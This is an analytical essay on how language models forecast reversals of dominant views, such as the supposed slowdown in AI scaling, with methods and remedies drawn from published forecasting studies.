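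The gains may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. All three concentrated on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Mathematics was also one of the two fields where the shortage of data had seemed worst in November 2024. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

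Narayanan and colleagues predicted that gains from inference scaling would be uneven and hard to forecast. They seem to have been right about the unevenness, but the leading reasoning models lie close to a straight line on the overall index.

### Did scaling slow down, or move?

The case for a slowdown rests on the size of final training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meanwhile, compute in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would be more than fiftyfold over the same period. Models such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat competitors' best models.

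Better software seems to have contributed more than larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. A threefold increase over two and a half years is a factor of 1.55 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the share of yearly progress that came from larger runs would then be at most about

$$\frac{\ln 1.55}{\ln 1.55 + \ln 6} \approx 0.20$$

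The two estimates come from different analyses, so a fifth is a rough figure. It would still be hard to reconcile with the claim that larger runs were the main source of progress.

On the other reading, developers kept adding compute but used it elsewhere. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. According to Epoch AI, media reports suggest that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or answering users. If those experiments produced the better software, the improvement was partly due to compute, although nobody knows how much.

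Pretraining may not have stopped working either. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 matched or exceeded that trend. This isn't strong evidence, because it applies one company's trend to another company's models, but it fits the idea that OpenAI shifted to reasoning because it was cheaper.

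Both readings can be true, since one concerns the final run and the other concerns all the compute a company uses, but they lead to different forecasts. If scaling had hit a limit, the large runs should not have come back, whereas if it had only moved, they should return once further gains from post-training became expensive. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at one per cent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

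OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a year later. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. OpenAI credits the model to large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because the number of GPUs doesn't show how long the run lasted or what share went to pretraining.

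Some definitions of compute would make the belief almost impossible to refute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, treats "effective compute" as the main driver of AI development, and effective compute rises with better algorithms as well as more chips. This definition may be useful for studying the economy, but if every better algorithm counts as more compute, capabilities rise with compute almost by definition. A forecasting question needs to name a physical quantity, such as the number of calculations in one model's final training run.

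### Forecasts that people built

Statistical forecasts fitted to the years when pretraining drove progress had the same weakness as language models that learned from those years, but the people who built the statistical forecasts could acknowledge it.

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict how well AI agents would do on hard tasks by early 2026. They compared six methods and chose one with two steps. First they fitted a straight line from a model's release date $x$ to its rating $z$ on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score $y$:

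$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ez+f)}}$$

Each method was tested by fitting it to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones, using 38 models in all. With ratings as the middle step, forecasts from the release date had a typical error of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, while forecasts from training compute had an error of 0.197. When the middle step was instead a single number summarising a model's scores on other benchmarks, the errors were 0.082 for release date and 0.105 for compute. Compute did slightly better only when the method skipped the middle step (0.119 against 0.125).

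A model's release date predicts its capabilities only because software and compute both improve over time. Compute alone doesn't account for the better software. However, there were few leading models to test on, so the differences could partly be chance.

Using the chosen method, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026 agents with the best supporting software would score 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and agents with a simple setup would score 54 per cent. They warned that nearly all their data came from models that had improved through pretraining, and that o1 might mark the start of a new paradigm, in which case progress could be faster than they had forecast.

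Their numerical forecast did not account for this warning. Their 95 per cent interval for when the best agents would reach 90 per cent ran from October 2025 to September 2027. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling their existing data, which measures the uncertainty if the old pattern continues but not the chance that it will change. A reader who saw only the interval would have thought the forecast more certain than the researchers did.

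Zhang and colleagues studied how good a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can become after post-training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve meant to lie above 98 per cent of the scores at each level of compute. They then checked whether 98 per cent of the models released in the next period also scored below it. If too many newer models scored above the curve, the old relationship between compute and scores no longer held.

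On four benchmarks the share was within two percentage points of the target. On difficult mathematics, too many newer models beat the earliest curve, and the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising. Compute therefore became a poor guide to a skill that new training methods had improved, though it remained a good guide to some others. Most of these periods lasted only three months, and the researchers tested only levels of compute they had already seen, so the four stable results don't show that the curves would hold for years or for much larger runs.

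Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training recipe could raise the attainable scores without more compute. Their method would detect this when the new models arrived but couldn't predict it.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves shows the same limit. Fitting separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later scores best on the three measures where progress sped up, but nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before such models existed. Extending the non-reasoning line to December 2025 gives an index score of about 141, while the best model by then scored 155.

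### Six questions for two models

A test of this belief could compare a model whose training data end in late 2023, when most writers expected larger training runs to bring rapid progress, with one whose data end in January 2025, soon after the reports of a slowdown. The table lists three questions for each model. The predicted answers are what the hypothesis implies if a model treats the view of its period as structural, not results from any model.

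| Cutoff | Question | Claim | Predicted answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1. If OpenAI releases GPT-5 by December 31, 2025, will its final training run have used at least 30 times GPT-4's compute? | Pretraining | Yes | No, on outside estimates |
| Late 2023 | 2. If OpenAI releases a model with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute by June 30, 2025, will it have the highest index score on that day? | Pretraining | Yes | No: GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and o1 142.7 |
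| Late 2023 | 3. Will the highest index score on December 31, 2024 be at least 13 points above GPT-4's? | Progress | Yes | Yes: o1 was 16.5 points above |
| January 2025 | 4. Will the highest index score rise by at least 9 points during 2025? | Progress | No | Yes: it rose by 12.4 points |
| January 2025 | 5. If OpenAI releases GPT-5 by December 31, 2025, will its final run have used less compute than that of OpenAI's largest earlier model? | Pretraining | Yes | Yes, very likely |
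| January 2025 | 6. Will OpenAI release a model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs by September 30, 2026? | Pretraining | No | Yes, according to Brockman |

The thresholds in questions 3 and 4 are based on the scores of models released before each cutoff. GPT-4 scored 13 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1. The index is newer than both cutoffs, so the tester would have to explain it in the prompt and supply the earlier scores. The prompt would also have to omit the fact that GPT-5 defines a point on the scale.

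A "yes" to question 1 or 2 alone wouldn't show the failure. A careful forecaster in late 2023 might have given 80 per cent, because each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times more compute than the last. The tester would then add evidence to the prompt, such as the reports of November 2024 and o1's score, and ask question 2 again. A forecaster who takes this evidence seriously should lower the figure a lot. A model that stays at 97 per cent would be treating the pretraining claim as structural.

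Question 4 can separate the effect of a dominant view from simple extrapolation, because the scores had been rising while headlines reported a slowdown. If a model forecasts a rise of 10 points from the unlabeled scores, but only 4 when told that they measure AI progress, opinions in its training text are a plausible cause of the difference. Models in the CUSP test predicted that a gain on a computer-use benchmark would come later than it did, but a late forecast alone can't show that such opinions caused the error.

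The predicted "no" depends on which view dominated in January 2025. If most writers thought that AI as a whole was slowing down, the prediction is right. If most thought that only pretraining had stalled and that inference scaling would take over, as Narayanan and colleagues describe it, a model that trusted them would answer "yes". The tester has to count the articles taking each view before seeing any forecasts, because otherwise either answer could be taken as support for the hypothesis.

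The answers could also come from a general tendency to answer "yes", which would produce four of the six predicted answers. Only questions 4 and 6 distinguish between the two explanations, so the tester should also ask every question in its reversed form.

Suitable models are hard to find. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, could serve as the earlier one if testing confirmed that its effective cutoff is the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not suit the later date, because its training data run six months past its reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and could include GPT-4.5's disappointing reception.

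Even with the right models, six questions would give little evidence of how often language models make this mistake. Questions 1, 2 and 5 all depend on OpenAI's move from larger pretraining runs to reasoning, so together they count as little more than one independent case. Anyone who writes such questions in late 2026 also knows the outcomes, so a fair test would include this belief only if it appeared in a random sample of texts from 2023 and early 2025.

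## Correcting a model's forecasts

If a test shows that a model underestimates the probability of reversals, the user can add information to the prompt, ask a different question or adjust the answer. If the model's parameters are public, the user can also train it further. Researchers have tried these remedies on ordinary forecasting questions and on series of numbers, but apparently not on a set of dominant views, so any estimate of how well they would work on reversals is partly a guess.

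### Adding current news

The obvious first step is to add recent news to the prompt, since a model can't use evidence it hasn't been given. Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* on 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 25 in each of six fields, all from the first seven months of 2025. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

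| Field | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Over all six fields, accuracy slipped from about 64 to 62 per cent. One question is worth four percentage points within a field, and all four models answered the same questions, so the smaller changes could easily be chance. (Accuracy is safer to use here than the Brier score. GPT-4.1 answered 88 per cent of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40, far worse than always saying 50 per cent. That would make sense if the scoring software sometimes read its confidence in a "no" as a probability of "yes".)

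Karkar and Chopra read the models' answers to find out how news could make forecasts worse. One question was whether the S&P 500 would stand above 6,050 on June 13. A model correctly said no without news, but said yes when given snippets about record highs and analysts raising their targets. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias. Another model correctly said no when asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 per cent by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading reports that they were likely to rise. A third question was whether "MATS" would open applications in March. The model had correctly taken this for an academic programme, but it changed both its interpretation and its answer after seeing search results that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

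The stock market case is the most worrying for forecasting reversals. Headlines contain the week's opinions as well as its facts, and these headlines reflected an expectation that the rise would continue. In November 2024, by contrast, headlines about AI would have pushed a model towards forecasting a slowdown that didn't come. News can therefore supply a missing fact while also replacing an old consensus with a newer one. Giving the model figures and official decisions instead of commentary might help, but Karkar and Chopra didn't compare the two.

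A user could also give the model the odds from a prediction market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models given both news and market prices stayed close to the market but usually gave less extreme probabilities. A model that avoids extremes in this way might put a reversal at 8 per cent when the market price implies 3, which could be mistaken for openness to the reversal. The comparison covers only outcomes that happened, so it can't show whether avoiding extremes made the forecasts better or worse.

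### Checking that the model revises enough

Once the news is in the prompt, the forecast should move by a sensible amount. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built the EvolveCast benchmark to measure this. They used yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with at least 100 human forecasts each. For each comment on a question, the researchers searched for news from the week before the comment and kept the article closest to it in meaning, which gave 1,613 question-news pairs.

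Each model made two forecasts, first as of the question's date and then as of the article's date with the headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the change between them with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. They didn't use the final outcome, because an outcome can't show how far a single article should have moved a forecast.

The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Their revisions matched the community's direction (up, down or no change) in 22 to 35 per cent of cases, while random choice would match in a third. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that models "often track the correct update direction". When the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the two larger reasoning models did better, at 47 and 49 per cent.

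The scoring may explain part of the poor result. Any movement in the community's forecast counted as a change, even from 60 to 61 per cent, but a model on a ten-point scale can only move in whole steps. The human and model scores may also measure different things. According to the paper's formulas, the human score is based on the probability people gave to the answer that turned out to be correct, while the model's score is its probability of "yes". Unless the researchers converted one into the other, a model that agreed with people would have counted as disagreeing whenever the answer was "no".

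Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models revise too little. Their main error measure doesn't distinguish revisions that are too small from those that are too large, so the better evidence is that the larger models strongly favoured "no change" when asked directly. The two larger reasoning models matched the community less often when given every earlier article as well as the latest (32 instead of 35 per cent, and 30 instead of 34). Telling the models the community's forecast brought no measurable improvement. All six models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so current commercial models may revise quite differently.

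A user can roughly check, without any human forecasts, whether a model revises its forecast enough in response to evidence. Before showing the evidence, the user asks the model for the probability of a reversal and for how much likelier such evidence would be if the view were about to fail than if it were going to hold. If the model gives 5 per cent and "four times", the evidence should raise the odds of a reversal from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17 per cent. If the model's forecast after seeing the evidence is 8 per cent, it has treated the evidence as only about 1.7 times likelier, and has revised too little by its own estimate.

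### Asking for the base rate and the opposing case

Forecasting coaches tell people to start from the base rate and to argue against their own conclusion. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same advice helps models. The study added 37 instructions, one at a time, to a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions that resolved that December. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

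| Added instruction | Change in Brier score | Mean probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.3% |
| Think in frequencies among similar cases | −0.014 | 42.7% |
| Start from the historical base rate | −0.011 | 42.8% |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 44.8% |
| Premortem (imagine how the forecast could fail) | −0.008 | 46.9% |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | 46.2% |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 45.8% |
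| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% |

The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so the best instruction improved them by about 6 per cent. In the main analysis, none of the improvements was significant after adjustment for the number of prompts. The two base-rate instructions were significant in a simpler analysis, but that analysis treated about 390 answers to only 100 questions as independent. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, combining the two base-rate instructions improved the score by only 0.004, a difference that chance could easily explain.

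Instructing the models to use Bayesian reasoning significantly harmed their forecasts. With that instruction, the average forecast was 20 percentage points away from 50 per cent, compared with 13 for the plain request, so the models became more confident without becoming more accurate.

Both base-rate instructions lowered the average probability of "yes" (last column), and together they lowered it to 38 per cent. If the question is whether a view will fail, these instructions could push an already low forecast lower. A user should therefore ask both whether the view will fail and whether it will hold.

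The model also has to choose which past cases count as similar. If asked how often progress in AI has stopped, it may find few or no cases and conclude that the base rate is close to zero. A better question is how often equally dominant views, in any field, failed within the same number of years. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't test instructions this specific.

Giving a model the base rate instead of asking the model for it may not help much either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tested this with an agent that could search for data. Giving the agent the historical rate for each type of question about a published statistic had a negligible effect on its accuracy.

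The same paper offers better evidence that writing down the opposing case helps. After every search, the agent updated a short record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. On 200 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the record lowered the Brier score of Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 0.045 to 0.025. The prompt already contained the market's price, which would have scored about 0.034. The agent's forecasts were therefore less accurate than the price without the record, and seem to have been slightly more accurate with it. Gemini 3 Flash also gained, but GPT-5.4 didn't. The experiment can't separate the effect of listing opposing evidence from that of the rest of the record.

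### Correcting the number by hand

If instructions don't move the model far enough, the user can combine its forecast with a base rate directly. Suppose the model gives a reversal 5 per cent, and 15 per cent of comparable views failed over the same period. Forecasters often average probabilities as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

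$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale the model's forecast is −2.94 and the base rate is −1.73. Their average is −2.34, which converts back to about 9 per cent.

Now suppose new evidence arrives that is four times likelier if the view is about to fail than if it will hold. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four:

$$\frac{0.088}{0.912}\times 4 \approx 0.386, \qquad \frac{0.386}{1+0.386} \approx 0.28$$

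The corrected forecast is about 28 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Weight on the model's forecast | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 80% | 6% | 21% |
| 50% | 9% | 28% |
| 20% | 12% | 36% |
| 0% | 15% | 41% |

A high weight on the model's forecast makes sense if the forecast reflects information about this particular view that the base rate leaves out, and a low weight if the model gives nearly every view about a 5 per cent chance of reversal. The user can choose a weight by checking which would have scored best on past questions.

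The factor of four should also come from past cases. Suppose 15 of 100 earlier views failed, and the same kind of warning appeared before 12 of those 15 failures (80 per cent) but also for 17 of the 85 views that held (20 per cent). The warning is four times as likely for a view that failed as for one that held. Of the 29 views with a warning, 12 (41 per cent) failed. This matches the bottom row of the table, so if the model's 5 per cent was due entirely to bias, even the corrected 28 per cent is too low.

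A user can easily count the same evidence twice. The model must give its 5 per cent forecast before it sees the warning, or the forecast will already reflect the warning. Several articles that repeat one report are a single piece of evidence. A user who multiplied the odds by four for each of three such articles would get 86 per cent instead of 28.

The arithmetic works if the inputs are good, but models don't seem to supply good inputs. Accuracy was lower when *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* replaced the agent's informal revisions with an explicit calculation from the model's own estimates of such factors. The paper also adjusted finished forecasts with a formula fitted to past results, which produced no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both results concern ordinary questions, where there may have been less bias to remove.

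### Training the model on better forecasts

A model's developer, or anyone if its parameters are public, can try to remove the bias itself. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tried to remove extrapolation bias from Qwen3-32B. They generated artificial series by the same rule that Bini and colleagues used, with six levels of persistence, and made about 30,000 training examples that each paired a series' past values with the best possible forecast. They left the original parameters fixed and trained a small added set, typically less than 1 per cent of the model's size. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

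To measure the bias, they compared the model's errors with its latest revisions:

$$x_{t+1} - F_t x_{t+1} = a + b\,(F_t x_{t+1} - F_{t-1} x_{t+1}) + \nu_t$$

The left side is the forecast error. The bracketed term is how much the model changed its forecast for the same period after seeing one more value. A coefficient $b$ of −0.456 means that when the model raised its forecast by 10, the outcome was typically about 4.6 lower than the new forecast, relative to a case with no revision. A model that reacted correctly would have a coefficient of zero.

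Gao and colleagues also had the model forecast the next monthly return of companies in the S&P 500 from their last twelve monthly returns, without giving it names or dates. For this task, they trained it on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 2016 to 2024. The last column shows how much the forecast rose for each additional percentage point in the latest month's return.

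| Version | $b$ at persistence 0 | $b$ at persistence 1 | Weight on latest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.456 | −0.260 | 0.394 |
| Told it is a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 | 0.430 |
| Warned against extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.150 | 0.234 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.073 | −0.027 | −0.120 |

The rational-investor prompt didn't help. Defining extrapolation bias and warning the model to avoid it helped somewhat, especially with stocks. After fine-tuning, $b$ didn't differ significantly from zero at any level of persistence.

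This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, but it covers a narrow task. The test series were new, yet they came from the same six processes as the training series. Forecasts two periods ahead also remained poor, and questions about reversals usually concern longer horizons. When persistence is zero, the best forecast is always 0. Half of the tuned model's one-period forecasts in that case fell between −0.01 and 0.77, while its two-period forecasts had a median of about 10.

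Gao and colleagues didn't test the tuned model on questions in words, so nobody knows whether it would also rely less on a consensus. Training a model directly on dominant views would be harder because there are far fewer of them than artificial series. The model's training data also already includes how most of them ended, so the training might teach it to recall outcomes instead of forecasting them.

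The scoring rule used as the training reward also affects how a model's forecasts improve. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with different scoring rules and divides their improvement into less bias, more use of relevant information and less random noise. Training on the Brier score increased the use of relevant information the most, while training on a logarithmic score was among the best at reducing bias. Two tuned models can therefore have similar Brier scores even if only one has become much less biased.

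### Changing the weights without new data

Could a developer estimate what next year's model would look like and use that one today? Madaan and colleagues, whose attempts to average or extrapolate a model's parameters came up earlier, found no method that reliably beat the latest model. To extrapolate, they extended the latest change:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

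Here $\theta_t$ stands for the current parameters, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$ for those of an earlier version, and $\alpha$ sets how far to go.

Averaging usually made predictions worse, probably because the older versions reflected older data. A third method multiplied the latest parameters by a number below one to make the model less confident. This lowered perplexity on news text and news summaries but did worse on other tasks, such as sorting scientific papers by subject. Extending the latest change did worst of the three, even though each version had started from the previous one to keep the changes smooth.

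Training on new data helps, but the help tends to come late for reversals. Until a view fails, each new month of text mostly repeats it, and afterwards the text reports the failure as a fact. Extrapolating the change in a model's parameters has a more basic problem, because it assumes that the next change will resemble the last one, and a reversal violates that assumption.

### Overcorrection

A model that once predicted too few reversals can end up predicting too many. Of the same 100 views, 29 had a warning and 15 failed. If a user starts every forecast at the base rate of 15 per cent and raises only those for views with a warning, to 41 per cent, the forecasts add up to about 23 reversals, eight more than happened.

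The mistake concerns the 71 views without a warning. Only 3 of them (4 per cent) failed, so the absence of a warning is evidence that a view will hold. A user who looks only for signs of failure will keep making this mistake.

Scoring only the 15 reversals would hide the overcorrection, because the overcorrected forecasts gave them an average chance of 36 per cent, slightly more than the 34 per cent from correct forecasts. The Brier score over all 100 views would hide it too, because the overcorrected forecasts score about 0.107, which is better than the 0.1375 for a model that always forecasts 5 per cent. A tester can find the error by grouping all 100 views by forecast. Of the 71 views given a 15 per cent chance of reversal, 68 held, but about 60 should have.

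Gao and colleagues compared a language model's stock forecasts before and after fine-tuning. In the test years, a company whose shares had risen by 10 per cent in one month tended to return about 0.5 percentage points less in the next. The original model forecast 3.9 points more. The fine-tuned model forecast 1.2 points less, which was the right direction but more than twice the actual reversal. It also forecast an average return of 2.9 per cent a month when the actual average was 1.1 per cent, although the original model had forecast the average correctly. The fine-tuned model's forecasts were still more useful than the original's because they tended to rise and fall with actual returns instead of against them, but they explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation.

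A blanket instruction such as "remember that trends often fail" carries the same risk. In the household surveys, models already predicted too much change in people's beliefs and spending, so the instruction would add to the error. A user should therefore fit any correction on one set of past questions and test it on a later set, counting forecast and actual reversals separately for each field.
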